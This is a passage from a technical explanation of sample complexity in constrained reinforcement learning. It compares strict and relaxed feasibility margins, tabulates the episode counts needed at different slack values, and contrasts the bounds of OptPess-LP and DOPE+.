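For strict feasibility, the algorithm combines optimistic cost estimates with a margin, as OptPess-PrimalDual does. The margin is κ = εφ/(2H). For relaxed feasibility, the algorithm uses no margin and trains against d + ε/2. The agent rebuilds its model of the environment only when its number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, which helps Liu and colleagues prove a tighter bound. They assume the agent knows the reward and cost functions, and the strict version also needs the value of φ.

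The table applies the formulas to a problem with 20 states, four actions, ten steps per episode and ε = 0.5. Relaxed feasibility requires 320,000 episodes regardless of the slack. All figures omit constant and logarithmic factors.

| Slack φ | Margin κ | Episodes for strict feasibility | Ratio to relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.125 | 1.28 million | 4 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 8 million | 25 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 32 million | 100 |
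| 0.5 | 0.0125 | 128 million | 400 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 3.2 billion | 10,000 |

The choice of limit therefore strongly affects how much data is needed. If the safest policy has a cost of 4.5, raising the limit from 5 to 5.5 doubles the slack and cuts the number of episodes to a quarter. Strict feasibility also requires more computation. At a slack of 0.5, the formulas give about 64 million rounds of planning before each episode, compared with 160,000 for relaxed feasibility.

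Even the strict version's guarantee covers only the final mixture of all the episodes' policies, so individual policies can exceed the limit during learning. OptPess-LP keeps every episode's policy feasible, but its proven bound requires about S²H times as many episodes (4,000 times in this example) to bring the average loss of reward down to ε. DOPE+ has a slower-growing bound, which lowers the factor to S, or 20, once there are enough episodes for the bound's other terms to become negligible.
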